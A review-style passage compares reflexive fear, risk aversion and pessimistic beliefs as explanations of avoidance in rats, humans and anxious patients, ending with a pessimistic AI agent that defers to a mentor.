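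They measure control by the difference in value between the best and worst actions. Suppose a simulated rat can pull a chain, press a lever or do nothing, and a shock is worth −1. If the rat avoids the shock 20% of the time whatever it does, every action is worth −0.8 and its control is zero. If pulling the chain avoids the shock 20% of the time and the other actions never do, the values are −0.8 and −1, so its control is 0.2. A rat that always pulls the chain gets as many shocks as a rat with no control, but in the simulations it was less likely to freeze.

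The model also keeps a general estimate of control that carries over from one situation to the next. Rigoli and colleagues exposed simulated rats to shocks that came 90% of the time regardless of what the rats did. They then introduced a new cue, after which pulling the chain prevented the shock 90% of the time. A rat that had been through 500 trials of uncontrollable shocks still acted on its calculations, but one that had been through 7,000 froze. This reproduces learned helplessness, which psychologists first observed in dogs that failed to escape avoidable shocks after receiving shocks they could not control.

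The two models make opposite predictions about a shock that always comes and that nothing can prevent. The shock is perfectly predictable, so in the Pavlovian avoidance model associability falls to zero and control shifts to the instrumental learner. In Rigoli and colleagues' model, the lack of control over the shock strengthens the Pavlovian response. The predictions reverse for the boxes. The boxes that an agent opens continue to surprise it, which keeps the Pavlovian response active in the first model. But the agent can always avoid harm by refusing, and in Rigoli and colleagues' model this control weakens the response.

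Mahajan and colleagues use surprise as a rough measure of uncontrollability, but they cite research suggesting that controllability, not predictability, may determine which system dominates. Rats freeze more after shocks they can't stop than after identical shocks they can stop, which fits Rigoli and colleagues' model. But Rigoli and colleagues note that those experiments did not test whether lack of control also disrupts goal-directed action.

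Associability also doesn't account for how close a threat is. Rigoli and colleagues' simulated rats relied more on the Pavlovian response when a shock was 3 seconds away than when it was 30 seconds away. An agent of this kind might decide to open a box across the room but stop with its hand on the lid, much as Miller's rats set off for the food and stopped halfway.

### Would a stronger dislike of pain do the same?

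An instrumental learner with no separate fear system would also avoid painful places if it gave punishments more weight. Mahajan and colleagues accept that this learner might produce similar behaviour, and they do not claim that a separate system is necessary.

For the box, the two explanations can be identical. When V_p is 0.6, the propensity to open minus the propensity to refuse is

(1 − ω) × 0.37 − ω × 0.6 = (1 − ω) × [0.97 − 0.6/(1 − ω)]

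The expression in square brackets is the value of opening to an agent that multiplies every loss by 1/(1 − ω). With a fixed weight of 0.5, the frightened agent therefore has the same preference as one that counts losses double. It acts on that preference slightly less consistently, because the factor outside the brackets shrinks the gap between the propensities.

Mahajan and colleagues reply that the brain circuits for Pavlovian fear are well known, while brain-imaging studies have not reliably located a general sensitivity to punishment. They also argue that a separate system keeps a memory of punishment that greater rewards cannot erase. If the prize in a harmless box rises from 1 to 5, V_p stays at 0.6, but Q(open) rises from 0.37 to 4.25, and one cannot tell from Q(open) alone that some boxes are dangerous.

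By itself, this memory gives limited protection. With ω at 0.5, the agent opens the box with the larger prize, just as the agent that counts losses double would. The memory matters more if ω can change. If the prize suddenly disappears, an agent with only one learner keeps opening boxes until enough disappointments bring its value for opening below zero. In the agent with two learners, the same disappointments also raise ω. If ω gets close to 1, the agent acts almost entirely on V_p and stops sooner.

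The explanations differ most clearly when holding back causes the harm. In another of Rigoli and colleagues' simulations, pulling the chain prevented the shock 20% of the time and freezing never did. The simulated rat at first acted on its calculations, but the frequent shocks strengthened its tendency to freeze, and freezing led to more shocks. Doubling the weight of each shock in a purely instrumental learner would instead make the rat pull the chain more often, because the difference in expected value between pulling it and doing nothing would grow from 0.2 to 0.4.

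## Is human hesitation under threat a reflex or a calculation?

Experimenters can look for a reflex in people, as in the simulated rat, by attaching a penalty to holding back. When Bach penalized delay in setting off towards a reward, people set off sooner. In experiments on whether people act at all, the tendency to hold back has been much more persistent.

### When waiting makes sense

In Bach's token game, up to six tokens appear one after another in each round, and each stays for 1.25 seconds on average. A player who leaves the safe square while the predator is awake loses every token from that round. If G is the value of the new token and L the value of the tokens already collected, setting off after a delay of t is worth

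G × (chance the token is still there at t) − L × (chance of getting caught when leaving at t)

The true chance of getting caught doesn't depend on how long the player waits, so a player who knows the odds should leave at once or not at all.

The answer changes for a player who thinks the predator is most alert when a token appears and then loses interest. Suppose, with invented numbers, that she puts her chance of getting caught at

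0.1 + 0.2 × e^(−5t)

This is 30% if she leaves immediately and about 10% if she waits a second. Her best delay is 0.22 seconds with two tokens to lose and 0.38 seconds with four. With four at stake, she would lose 0.2 tokens on average by leaving immediately but gain about 0.2 by waiting 0.38 seconds. Doubling both parts of the danger would lengthen her delay exactly as much as doubling the tokens at stake.

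Bach proved that waiting is optimal if the expected loss at first falls faster than the expected gain and later falls more slowly. In that case, a slightly larger loss or a slightly more dangerous predator lengthens the best delay. If the danger is constant, neither changes the best delay.

The assumption that leaving early is more dangerous than leaving late has some basis, since Bach points out that food and predators tend to turn up together for many species. It amounts to a pessimistic prior about when harm will come. This prior discourages players from gathering the evidence that would correct it, because they can only find out that leaving early is no more dangerous by doing it.

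### The sleeping predator

In the first version of the game, 20 players delayed longer when the threat or the possible loss was greater. The increase was roughly linear in both, as expected if people assume that danger peaks when a token appears.

Bach considered several more ordinary explanations. Players could not have been gathering information, because there was none to gather. They didn't need the time to decide whether to go, since they could decide before the token appeared. They weren't slowing down to avoid mistakes either, since they moved in the correct direction 97% of the time and longer delays did not improve this. Waiting an extra 100 milliseconds shortened the trip back to safety by less than one millisecond.

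In this version, the stakes grew during each round, so players always had the most to lose near the end. Khemka, Barnes and colleagues (2017), in *Dissecting the Function of Hippocampal Oscillations in a Human Anxiety Model*, separated the possible loss from the time elapsed in a round by setting a new possible loss on each trial. In groups of 20 and 23 people, delays again increased with both the threat and the possible loss.

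A reflex could produce the same pattern if it had evolved for places where food attracts predators. To test whether the predator itself mattered, Bach had 22 other people play a version without one. They moved a lever to collect tokens, and "static noise" could wipe out their winnings. The odds and key presses were the same as before. Delays rose with threat and possible loss about as much as in the original game, but they were shorter overall, averaging 501 milliseconds compared with 576.

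Bach takes the difference as a sign that people calculate a delay to suit each environment, but a reflex explains it at least as well. The odds and stakes were the same in both versions, so there is no obvious reason for a pure calculation to give a delay 75 milliseconds shorter for static, unless people assumed that the danger from static passes sooner than that from a predator. A picture of a predator might add a fixed delay to a calculated one. Different people also played the two versions, which may account for some of the difference.

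A further experiment, in which 20 players used a joystick, shows that the delay arises before movement, while people are preparing to act. Players made fewer small, abandoned movements when the threat was high, whereas a reflex that stopped movements already under way should have produced more. A higher threat also did not slow players once they had started moving. A reflex could still interfere during preparation, and Bach concedes that the experiments do not rule out a Pavlovian influence.

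Bach also worked backwards from the delays to the belief about danger that would make them optimal. A simple declining curve reproduced the general rise in delay, though not all its irregularities. As Bach says, finding such a belief doesn't show that anybody held it.

### When waiting is dangerous

A year later, Bach varied whether waiting protected players, using 38 new participants in two groups. One group started each trial in the safe place, as before. The other started outside it, where the predator could catch them while they hesitated. These players could approach the token or escape to safety.

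Players who started outside set off about 150 milliseconds sooner. They also sped up more with practice. Their average delay fell from 404 to 358 milliseconds between the first 45 rounds and the next 45, while the protected group's fell from 515 to 507. A reflex unaffected by its consequences should not have changed this way, so Bach concludes that the delay is at least partly instrumental.

Most of the difference between the groups was present in the first 45 rounds, when it averaged 111 milliseconds. The exposed players may have learned very quickly, or worked out from the rules that they should hurry. Bach also suggests that starting outside the safe place may be a cue that triggers a shorter delay. The exposed group's larger improvement with practice is evidence that this isn't the whole explanation, but it accounts for only 38 milliseconds of the difference. The exposed group also faced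 milder predators, which Bach made wake at a sixth of the rate to allow for the longer exposure, and people generally wait less when the predator is milder.

Pure calculation does not explain well why exposed players who approached took longer to do so when the threat was higher. A more dangerous predator gives someone already exposed a reason to move sooner, because every moment outside is riskier. The slowing was smaller than in the protected group. Some of these players may have been torn between approaching and escaping, which would also take time. If that does not explain the delay, it looks like a leftover reflex that its consequences weakened but did not eliminate.

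### Expecting danger when a reward appears

An instrumental delay need not involve foresight. A player might just learn from being caught that slow starts end badly. To plan a delay, she would need a belief about when the predator wakes. Another experiment in Bach's paper tested for that belief in a task where the predator could not harm her.

After playing the token game, 20 people stayed in the safe place and tried to catch the predator awake by pressing a key. They had six attempts per round and could earn a reward if they succeeded. Tokens still appeared, but Bach told the players they were irrelevant. The predator was no more likely to be awake after a token appeared than at any other time, so it made no difference when players pressed the key.

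People pressed mostly just after a token had appeared. A mixture of presses tied to the tokens and presses spread evenly over the round best described their behaviour. The evenly spread presses made up an estimated 35% of the total in the first block and 41% in the second. People could see after each press whether the predator was awake, so they had a chance to discover that tokens didn't matter, but their behaviour changed only a little. Bach suggests that they began with a precise prior, closer to the boxes' Beta(10, 90) than to Beta(1, 9).

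The belief may have come from the game rather than from nature. In the token game, an awake predator showed itself only when the player was outside the safe place, and players usually went out to fetch a token, so almost all their sightings of awake predators came around the time that tokens appeared. The presses might not reflect a belief at all, since players had just spent 90 rounds pressing a key whenever a token appeared and still did so in occasional rounds of the old game. Bach acknowledges that the experiment cannot show that people use such a belief to time their approach. It shows that they behave as though they hold the belief that a planned delay would require.

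### Pressing and not pressing

Go/no-go tasks put reflex and calculation in conflict more directly. In *Go and no-go learning in reward and punishment* (Guitart-Masip, Huys and colleagues, 2012), 47 adults saw one of four abstract pictures on each of 240 trials and had to learn by trial and error whether to press a button. Two pictures offered a chance to win £1, and the other two carried a risk of losing £1. In each pair, pressing was right for one picture and not pressing for the other. The right response gave the better result 80% of the time.

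Overall, people learned equally well from wins and losses. But they were better at pressing to win than at pressing to avoid a loss, and better at holding back to avoid a loss than to win. The prospect of a loss seems to have inhibited them even when holding back caused the loss.

The model that fitted best gives the two responses these weights:

press: Q(press) + b + πV

don't press: Q(don't press)

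Here Q is the learned value of each response, b is a constant readiness to press, and V is the learned value of the picture regardless of what the player does. The parameter π sets the strength of the Pavlovian influence. A player who always presses correctly to avoid a loss still loses £1 on a fifth of trials, so V stays negative and continues to reduce her tendency to press. When she has to hold back to win, V grows as she improves, which strengthens her urge to press even though pressing is the wrong response.

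This experiment comes closer than most to comparing two explanations of hesitation, a separate avoidance system and a dislike of losses. Someone who disliked losses more than she enjoyed wins should learn faster from both loss pictures, whichever response each picture required. Guitart-Masip and colleagues fitted a model that could weight wins and losses differently, and it did worse than the Pavlovian model. They didn't test a prior that linked losses to acting, such as a belief that danger is best left alone, which would lead to the same mistakes at first.

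Such a belief should fade with evidence unless it is very inflexible. Across five experiments in *Overcoming Pavlovian bias in semantic space*, Ereira, Pujol and colleagues (2021) found that the bias resisted unlearning in most versions of their task, but training reduced it when people learned about verbal meanings rather than movements. *Pupil dilation reflects effortful action invigoration in overcoming aversive Pavlovian biases* reports a preregistered replication of the basic effect, in which people pressed more for pictures that offered a win than for those that threatened a loss.

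### A reflex that depends on control

The strength of the bias may itself result from a kind of calculation. Dorfman and Gershman (2019), in *Controllability governs the balance between Pavlovian and instrumental action selection*, treat the two systems as rival ways to predict reward. The instrumental predictor has more values to learn, so chance outcomes distort its predictions more. When a person's actions make little difference to what happens, the extra detail doesn't improve the predictions, and she does better relying on the simpler Pavlovian predictor. With enough data, the distortion disappears and the instrumental predictor takes over.

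Two online experiments tested this, with 185 and 129 people in the analysis. One picture rewarded pressing 75% of the time, and another rewarded not pressing 75% of the time. A third picture set the level of control. Pressing for it brought a reward 80% of the time in the high-control condition and 50% in the low-control one. In both experiments, people had a stronger bias towards pressing when control was low, though the effects were small. The bias also declined over the trials, and a model that adjusted the Pavlovian weight to experience fitted better than one with a fixed weight.

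These experiments involved no losses, so they are about excessive approach rather than caution. Dorfman and Gershman expected the reverse pattern for punishments, with people holding back more when they have less control, but did not test it. Some evidence from the brain suggests that people keep track of how much control they have. *Neural signatures of arbitration between Pavlovian and instrumental action selection* (Gershman, Guitart-Masip and Cavanagh, 2021) found that slow rhythms over the frontal cortex varied with a model-based estimate of how much control people thought they had.

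### Shocks that no choice can prevent

A person who chooses by weighing consequences has no reason to let a danger unrelated to the task affect her choices. Binti Affandi, Pike and Robinson (2021), in *Threat of shock promotes passive avoidance, but not active avoidance*, used this reasoning to look for a reflex in 59 healthy people. In some blocks, participants knew they might get an unpleasant electric shock at any time, whatever they did, while in others they were safe. In both kinds of block, they learned from points won and lost which shapes required them to press a key, leave it alone, release it or keep holding it.

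Binti Affandi and colleagues used the separate responses to distinguish passive from active avoidance, in which a person does something to get away. Under threat, people were right on about 40% of the trials that required press responses to avoid a possible loss, compared with 49% when those responses could bring a win. They found no significant gap in the safe blocks, or under threat when the responses involved releasing the key. They conclude that threat promoted passive but not active avoidance, perhaps because holding back saves energy.

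This is some of the more direct evidence for an influence of threat that doesn't depend on consequences, but it is not strong. The crucial interaction was only modestly significant (p = 0.027). The test of active avoidance was also flawed, because a prompt to hold the key down revealed which trials involved releasing it. In an earlier experiment by Gorka and colleagues, threat did make people release a key more readily, but a correct response could prevent the shock, so they had good reason to do so.

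The fitted model was of the same type as Guitart-Masip and colleagues', and its Pavlovian parameter did not change under threat. Binti Affandi and colleagues suggest that threat might inhibit people through some other process, or that the parameter fails to capture the whole Pavlovian effect. An extra source of inhibition that isn't tied to the value of each shape would still be a separate avoidance system, but not the one in the model.

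### Stinging jellyfish

Mahajan and colleagues used a virtual reality experiment with 28 healthy people to test their model, in which surprise strengthens the Pavlovian influence. On each of 240 trials, a jellyfish appeared and took on one of four colours. Participants either reached to touch it or pulled their hand back, then received either a painful electric shock or no shock.

Touching was the better response to one colour of jellyfish, and withdrawing was better for another. In each case, the better response led to a shock 20% of the time and the worse one 80% of the time. For the other two colours, the chance of a shock was 50% whatever people did during the first half of the experiment. In the second half, touching became the better response to one and withdrawing to the other, with the same odds as for the first two colours. Mahajan and colleagues expected people to withdraw too often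 at first, and less often once they could control the outcome.

The study compared four models by how well each was expected to predict choices not used to fit it. Adding a constant bias to a simple learning model improved the score by 242 points. For most people, this bias was towards touching rather than withdrawing. Adding a fixed Pavlovian influence improved the score by only 12 more points, but letting its weight vary with surprise added another 84. The results were similar when the models also accounted for reaction times. The model with the variable weight fitted best, and that weight declined during the experiment.

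The direct measures of behaviour were less clear. Mahajan and colleagues compared how often and how fast people withdrew, but neither measure showed a significant withdrawal bias in the first half (p = 0.0504 for choices and 0.088 for reaction times) or a significant decline (p = 0.76 and 0.149). They explain that such measures can't distinguish a reflexive withdrawal from a random try, and that a model that tracks learning from trial to trial can do this better. *Transcranial Direct Current Stimulation above the Medial Prefrontal Cortex Facilitates Decision-Making* reports the same discrepancy. Its fitted Pavlovian parameter changed roughly as predicted, but a direct index of the bias did not differ between groups with high and low control.

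This could mean that fitting a model reveals an effect that is hidden in the averages. But a parameter can also reflect something it wasn't meant to measure, as α may have done in the mice that already knew the object. Everyone in the jellyfish experiment saw the uncontrollable colours first, so a weight that falls over time could reflect anything else that faded, such as unfamiliarity with the task. Mahajan and colleagues accept that a stringent test would also need colours that became less predictable.

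Reviewers for the journal *eLife* disagreed about how much the experiment shows. One reviewer of the first version thought that the data did not support Mahajan and colleagues' conclusions and that the task was not designed to reveal how such a bias arises. The reviewer asked who would touch a stinging jellyfish 88 times, roughly the average number of shocks, and where in real life pulling away from one leads to a sting. Mahajan and colleagues replied that they needed the odd condition to balance the design and isolate the bias. In the final reviews, the same reviewer still called the task "somewhat artificial", while another considered the human testing fairly limited but enough to show that the model can account for people's behaviour.

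Both comparisons use the same four models, and none has a CVaR objective or a Bayesian prior. This is a more serious gap for the question of reflex or calculation. Leaving out CVaR probably matters less than leaving out the prior. The only outcomes are a shock or no shock, so an agent that maximises CVaR prefers whichever response has the lower chance of a shock, or has no preference if both chances are at least α. When the odds are known, it therefore has no particular tendency to withdraw.

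A pessimistic prior is a closer alternative to the flexible model because it predicts much the same behaviour. Someone who already believes that jellyfish sting when touched will withdraw too often at first and less often as she learns. This explanation requires only a common belief about jellyfish, not a separate fear system. Telling participants the odds for each colour would have helped to distinguish the two explanations.

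### Delay, choice and withdrawal

Bach's results and the go/no-go results conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different behaviours. Bach timed people who had already chosen to go. The go/no-go tasks recorded whether people acted, and the jellyfish task recorded which way they moved. A person could calculate when to set off and still be reflexively reluctant to press a button that might prevent a loss. These reflexes may also differ from one another, since the threat of shock impaired pressing but had no clear effect on letting go.

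The findings do seem to differ on whether holding back goes away when it becomes harmful. Bach's exposed players hesitated less, while the bias in Ereira and colleagues' experiments mostly persisted. However, Dorfman and Gershman's theory is consistent with both results. The length of the delay affects the danger for an exposed player but not for one in the safe place, so the exposed player has more control. A reflex that weakens with control would shorten her delay without any calculation of how long to wait. Bach's finding is therefore good evidence against a rigid reflex but much weaker evidence against one that weakens with control.

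The direction of the effect is more informative than its size, because an exposed player who calculates should leave sooner when the predator is more dangerous, while a reflex of any strength should make them leave later. The exposed players left later, which suggests that some of their hesitation did not serve them. It is hard to say how much, because they could also escape. If the experiment removed that option and showed people beforehand that the predator wakes at random, a calculating player would have no reason to slow down for a more dangerous predator.

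## What do the choices of anxious people say about the three accounts?

Anxious people avoid more than others, so whichever parameter produces caution should differ in them. They might expect more harm, weigh bad outcomes more heavily, or hold back more even when that leads to worse outcomes.

### Gambles with stated odds

Charpentier, Aylward and colleagues (2017), in *Enhanced Risk Aversion, But Not Loss Aversion, in Unmedicated Pathological Anxiety*, asked 25 people with generalised anxiety disorder and 23 healthy people to choose between a sure option and a gamble 296 times. Every gamble had two equally likely outcomes. Some gambles offered a gain or nothing, and the alternative was a smaller sure gain. Others offered a gain or a loss, and the alternative was £0. The model they fitted values a gamble at

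0.5 × gain^ρ − 0.5 × λ × loss^ρ

and a sure gain at gain^ρ. Here λ is loss aversion. When ρ is below 1, each extra pound counts for less than the one before, so the person prefers a sure gain to a gamble with the same average.

Loss aversion was almost the same in the two groups (2.01 in the patients and 2.07 in the healthy group), but ρ was lower in the patients (0.56 against 0.88). At those averages, a patient would accept a sure £2.93 in place of an even chance of £10, while a healthy person would want £4.53. An agent that maximises CVaR would value the gamble at the same amounts with α at about 0.71 for the patient and 0.91 for the healthy person.

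This favours a risk-averse objective over a pessimistic prior, since such a prior should not affect gambles with known odds. It gives little support to a separate system triggered by threat, because the patients held back more even from gambles that could not lose money. Participants also memorised a pair of pictures before each choice, and pictures of fearful faces changed neither parameter. *Anxiety promotes memory for mood-congruent faces but does not alter loss aversion* likewise reports that the threat of an electric shock did not affect loss aversion.

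However, the patients may not have believed the odds. Charpentier and colleagues suggest that anxious people may overestimate the chance of whichever outcome is worse. A risk-neutral person who thought her chance of winning £10 was 29% would also value the gamble at about £2.93. Because all the gambles had the same odds, her valuations would match the patient's for any prize, as long as no loss was possible. Asking the patients how likely they thought they were to win would have helped.

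The model implies that the patients were less willing to risk a loss than healthy people, even though the two groups were equally loss averse. At the average parameter values, a patient would want a possible gain of about £35 before risking £10 on a coin toss, and a healthy person about £23. The gap comes almost entirely from the patients' lower ρ, which makes a large gain seem not much better than a small one.

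*Risk and Loss Aversion and Attitude to COVID and Vaccines* (Ferrari, Alexander and Seriès, 2025) reports the reverse result from a shorter, online version of the task with 115 people. The 54 people with more anxiety symptoms were more loss-averse than the other 61 (2.54 against 2.13), but no more risk-averse. The sample gave a 95% chance of detecting a difference in risk aversion as big as the one Charpentier and colleagues found. Ferrari and colleagues point out that they recruited from the general population, not diagnosed patients. They also told people to win as much as possible and showed the result of every gamble, which may have encouraged everyone to take risks.

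Their loss-aversion result is fragile, though. It came from a version of the model that gave the anxious and less anxious groups separate averages, which pulls each person's estimate towards their own group's average. A version that treated everyone as one population fitted slightly better, and there the correlation between anxiety and loss aversion fell just short of significance (p = 0.072). Zbozinek, Charpentier and colleagues (2021) modelled attitudes to risk, ambiguity and losses together and found no significant effect of trait anxiety, which is how anxious a person generally is, as measured by a questionnaire.

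### Expecting to fail later

We can't tell from a single gamble what people expect of their own later choices. Zorowitz, Momennejad and Daw (2020), in *Anxiety, Avoidance, and Sequential Evaluation*, propose that anxious people expect to handle danger badly when they reach it. A danger that someone can reliably avoid later should pose little threat now. For example, a pedestrian who trusts herself to obey traffic signals needn't stay indoors to avoid cars.

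Theirs is a simulation study, which compares the model's behaviour with published findings but doesn't fit it to anyone's choices. The model values an action a in state s at

Q(s, a) = r + γ × [w × max Q(s′, a′) + (1 − w) × min Q(s′, a′)]

averaged over the states s′ that might come next. The maximum is the value of the best action available there, and the minimum is the value of the worst. An agent with w at 1 expects to choose well from then on, and an agent with w at 0 expects always to choose the worst action. Zorowitz and colleagues took this "β-pessimistic" value function from earlier work on reinforcement learning.

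Suppose a path leads past four benches to a cliff. At each bench a walker can turn back, which is worth 0, or walk on. Going over the cliff costs 10, and nothing happens by chance. With w at 0.5 and no discounting, walking on is worth

from bench 4: −10

from bench 3: 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × (−10) = −5

from bench 2: 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × (−5) = −2.5

from bench 1: 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × (−2.5) = −1.25

With w at 1, the last three values would all be zero, because the walker would expect to turn back in time. If bench 2 also had a view worth 1, walking there from bench 1 would be worth 1 − 1.25 = −0.25 to the walker with w at 0.5, so she would miss a view she could have enjoyed safely. She would go only if w were above about 0.54.

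She knows where the cliff is and gives the fall its proper weight, but she wrongly predicts that she will lack control at the later benches. She always takes the action she values most, and at bench 4 she would turn back. She never gets that far, so, like someone in a learning trap, she gets no evidence that she can trust herself.

A risk-averse objective would not produce this fear. An agent that maximises nested CVaR and expects to choose well would value the walk to bench 2 at 1 whatever its α, because the walk has no chance outcomes to overweight. The two accounts become harder to separate if the walker might slip. Zorowitz and colleagues note that pessimism about how the world will respond leads to much the same behaviour as pessimism about oneself, and that both resemble risk-sensitive methods from engineering.

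The best evidence cited for the model is an experiment by Fung and colleagues in which people gathered points while a virtual predator approached. People with higher trait anxiety fled earlier from slow predators but not from fast ones. The model predicts this because people facing a fast predator have no later decision to make, so mistrust of their later decisions can't make them flee earlier. A general dislike of losses should make anxious people flee earlier from both, unless fast predators leave too little time for any difference to show. But the result also fits Gray's distinction between anxiety and fear.

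The other findings are less decisive. In the model's version of the balloon task, pessimistic agents stop pumping earlier, as anxious people do, but so would risk-averse agents. The model can also reproduce the slower approaches of anxious players in Bach's token game, but only if we also assume that people act more slowly when an action has less advantage over the alternative.

People usually prefer an option that lets them choose again later, even when the extra choice doesn't improve their prospects. Someone who expects to choose badly should value that freedom less, so Zorowitz and colleagues make a more distinctive prediction: anxious people will have a weaker preference for such options, or even the opposite one. This was untested when they wrote.

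The model also offers a possible reason why avoidance might persist after therapy has corrected the belief. If the walker has learned the value of each bench from the next one along, the old values remain when w returns to 1, and she has to relearn them step by step.

### Learning about screams and shocks

In *Approach-avoidance reinforcement learning as a translational and computational model of anxiety-related avoidance*, Yamamori, Robinson and Roiser (2023) studied how anxiety affects learning by having people choose between two pictures 200 times. One picture paid a coin more often but sometimes also produced a loud scream, which the other never did. The probabilities drifted, so people had to keep learning. The researchers tested 369 people online, then repeated the study with 629 others.

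In both samples the best model had four parameters. A player learns the probability of a coin, Q_r, and of a scream, Q_p, with a separate learning rate for each. She then gives each picture the weight

W = β_r × Q_r − β_p × Q_p

where β_r and β_p are her sensitivities to coins and screams. People who said afterwards that the task had made them more anxious chose the safe picture slightly more often and earned fewer coins. They also had a lower ratio of β_r to β_p, and this ratio statistically accounted for part of the link between anxiety and avoidance.

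This result fits a risk-averse objective, in which anxious people may mind the scream more, but it could also arise if they persistently overestimate the chance of a scream, because only the product β_p × Q_p affects choice. The drifting probabilities and the separate learning rates limit this confusion, since a pessimistic starting belief should fade as the player hears what happens. None of the models included a starting belief or a Pavlovian influence, so the study can't show whether either would have explained the avoidance better.

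The players also set their own volume. Someone who played the screams louder would have had good reason to feel anxious and to avoid them. When Yamamori and colleagues adjusted for how unpleasant people found the sound, anxiety still predicted avoidance, but the sensitivity ratio no longer explained the link between the two.

Usée, Schmidt and colleagues (2025) did include a starting belief in *Agent-Based Behavioral Modeling of Human Associative Learning*. Their 50 participants, mostly students, searched for coins under 16 circles on a screen and sometimes got an annoying but painless electric shock. The circles formed one of four patterns, each with few or many coins and a 10% or 80% chance of a shock. In the phase the researchers modelled, participants had to click every circle before moving on, so they could not avoid the evidence. After each search, they said which combination of coins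 and shocks the pattern stood for.

Usée and colleagues compared nine models, including random guessing, rules that used only the latest outcome, and several kinds of learner. The best model was a learner with an adjustable starting expectation about shocks. It codes a search without a shock as +1 and a search with one as −1, and moves its estimate part of the way towards each result. It classes a pattern as dangerous when the estimate falls below zero. If the estimate starts at 0.2 and moves a tenth of the way each time, one shock lowers it to 0.08 and a second to about −0.03, so the learner needs two shocks to class the pattern as dangerous, rather than the one it would need if the estimate started at zero.

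They added this parameter because people made optimistic mistakes. Participants correctly identified the low-shock patterns 88% of the time but the high-shock patterns only 48% of the time, usually because they took a dangerous pattern for a safe one. If people generally expect unfamiliar things to hurt them, they should have more often taken safe patterns for dangerous ones. The shocks were mild and a wrong answer had no penalty, so people might be more pessimistic when they have more to lose. Running the task with anxious patients would show whether they start from a different expectation.

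The avoidance-system account also has some support from research on patients. Yamamori and Robinson describe work in which people with pathological anxiety had a stronger Pavlovian bias towards holding back, especially under the threat of a shock. This bias fits the account better than a general preference for safe options does, because it persists when a person has to act to avoid harm.

### When anxious people explore more

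*A neural and behavioral trade-off between value and uncertainty underlies exploratory decisions* (Aberg, Toren and Paz, 2021) reports that people with higher trait anxiety explored more, although all three accounts seem to imply that they would explore less. The 28 participants, whose anxiety was in the normal range, repeatedly chose among three slot machines with slowly changing payouts. In one condition they won points, and in the other they tried to lose as few as possible. Aberg and colleagues counted a choice as exploratory if the player switched to a machine that was not the best according to their fitted model. The share of such choices rose with anxiety (the correlation was 0.57 for gains and 0.71 for losses).

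The best of their 12 models gave each machine the utility

β_Q × expected points + β_T × turns since last chosen + β_S × (1 if not chosen last time, otherwise 0)

More anxious players had a higher β_T, so they were more drawn to machines they had not checked for a while. They also had a lower β_Q, so expected points influenced them less. Their tendency to switch at random, β_S, was no different. Some extra checking helped, but players who explored the most did worse than those who explored a moderate amount.

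We would expect the opposite if anxious people had a low α of the kind Gagne and Dayan fitted in the two-step task. Such an α should keep players away from a neglected machine because its payout is uncertain. A pessimistic belief that neglected machines have got worse should also keep players away.

One way to reconcile the findings is to suppose that anxious people dislike uncertainty and try to reduce it. At the slot machines, players had to choose every turn and risked only a few points, so looking was the easiest way to reduce uncertainty. Where looking could bring a scream or a shock, anxious people may prefer to stay away, even though this leaves them uncertain. If so, the models need a separate value for resolving uncertainty, which none of the three accounts provides. An experiment could test this by having the same people play the slot machines with and without a small chance of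 a shock.

### How much the correlations can show

Aberg and colleagues' correlations are large, but their sample of 28 people is too small to estimate them precisely. The 95% confidence interval for the correlation between anxiety and β_T when players faced losses runs from about 0.1 to 0.7. Yamamori and colleagues tested far more people and found a much weaker effect. Their correlation between anxiety and the sensitivity ratio was equivalent to about 0.15, which accounts for roughly 2% of the variation between people in that ratio.

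Unreliable measures weaken a correlation, so the true correlation may be stronger than the observed one. Yamamori and colleagues retested 57 people at least ten days later, and most measures had reliabilities between 0.4 and 0.77. If the sensitivity ratio and the anxiety rating both had a reliability of 0.6, an observed correlation of 0.15 would imply a true one of 0.15/0.6 = 0.25, which leaves about 94% of the variation unexplained. The learning rate for screams had a reliability of −0.45, meaning that people with a high value in the first session tended to have a low one in the second. Anxious people appeared to learn more slowly about screams, but this measure is too unstable to support much of a conclusion about them.

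The gambling model has a different weakness. In Ferrari and colleagues' data, the estimate of ρ correlated strongly (−0.62) with the parameter for how consistently people choose. A change in attitude to risk may therefore be hard to distinguish from a change in consistency, and their more anxious participants did choose less consistently.

Studies also differ in what they count as anxiety. Yamamori and colleagues' finding concerns the anxiety participants reported feeling during the task. Participants' clinical anxiety symptoms did not predict how often they avoided the scream, although only 16% of the first sample and 20% of the second had clinically relevant levels. Ferrari and colleagues used two questionnaires whose scores correlated at 0.83, but only one questionnaire's scores were related to loss aversion. Yamamori and Robinson describe a study in which people with more anxious thoughts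 learned more from threat than from safety, while people with more bodily symptoms, such as sweating and muscle tension, showed the reverse.

Each study could also find differences only in the parameters its model included. The gambling model has no parameter for mistaken beliefs about the odds, and Usée and colleagues' model has none for how much a person minds a shock. If people differ in something a model leaves out, that difference may appear in a parameter the model includes. Averaging over patients could also hide differences among them, if some avoid because they mistrust their own future choices and others because they dislike gambles. Zorowitz and colleagues recommend giving the same patients several tasks, each designed to isolate one belief.

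## What happened when the three designs were built into artificial agents?

Engineers have built versions of all three designs but have tested most of them only in small simulated worlds. The most ambitious pessimistic agent exists only as a mathematical definition, with proofs about how it would behave.

### Planning for the worst plausible world

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, wanted an agent that would avoid disasters its designers had not thought to describe. Their agent holds many world models, each a complete hypothesis about what its actions lead to, and updates their probabilities by Bayes' rule. Starting with the most probable model, it adds models to a set until their combined probability exceeds a threshold β. It then chooses the policy π with the best worst case:

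max over π of min over ν in the set of V_ν(π)

Here V_ν(π) is the value of the policy if model ν is true, on a scale from 0 to 1.

Suppose a routine job is worth 0.5 under every model. Opening a new kind of box is worth 0.8 under a model with probability 0.9, 0.4 under one with probability 0.08, and 0 under one with probability 0.02. Opening is worth about 0.75 on average, so a risk-neutral agent would open the box. With β at 0.85, Cohen and Hutter's agent considers only the most probable model and also opens the box. With β at 0.95, it also considers the model under which opening is worth 0.4, so it does the routine job instead.

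On its own, this agent would keep avoiding options it is pessimistic about and never learn whether they are good, so Cohen and Hutter give it a mentor, who may be a person. At each step, the agent randomly draws a world model and a model of the mentor's behaviour from its beliefs, then calculates the reward the mentor would get in that world. If this exceeds the agent's own worst-case reward by more than a random margin, the mentor chooses the action. In the example, the agent might draw the world where the box is worth 0.8 and a mentor who would open it. It would then hand over control whenever the margin was below 0.3. If the mentor opened the box and got a high reward, the agent would assign less probability to the more pessimistic models.

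Cohen and Hutter proved that in the long run the agent gets at least as much reward as its mentor and almost stops asking for help. It can also outperform the mentor. For example, if the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between an action with a reward of 1 and one with a reward of 0.5, the agent ends up taking the better action more than half the time.

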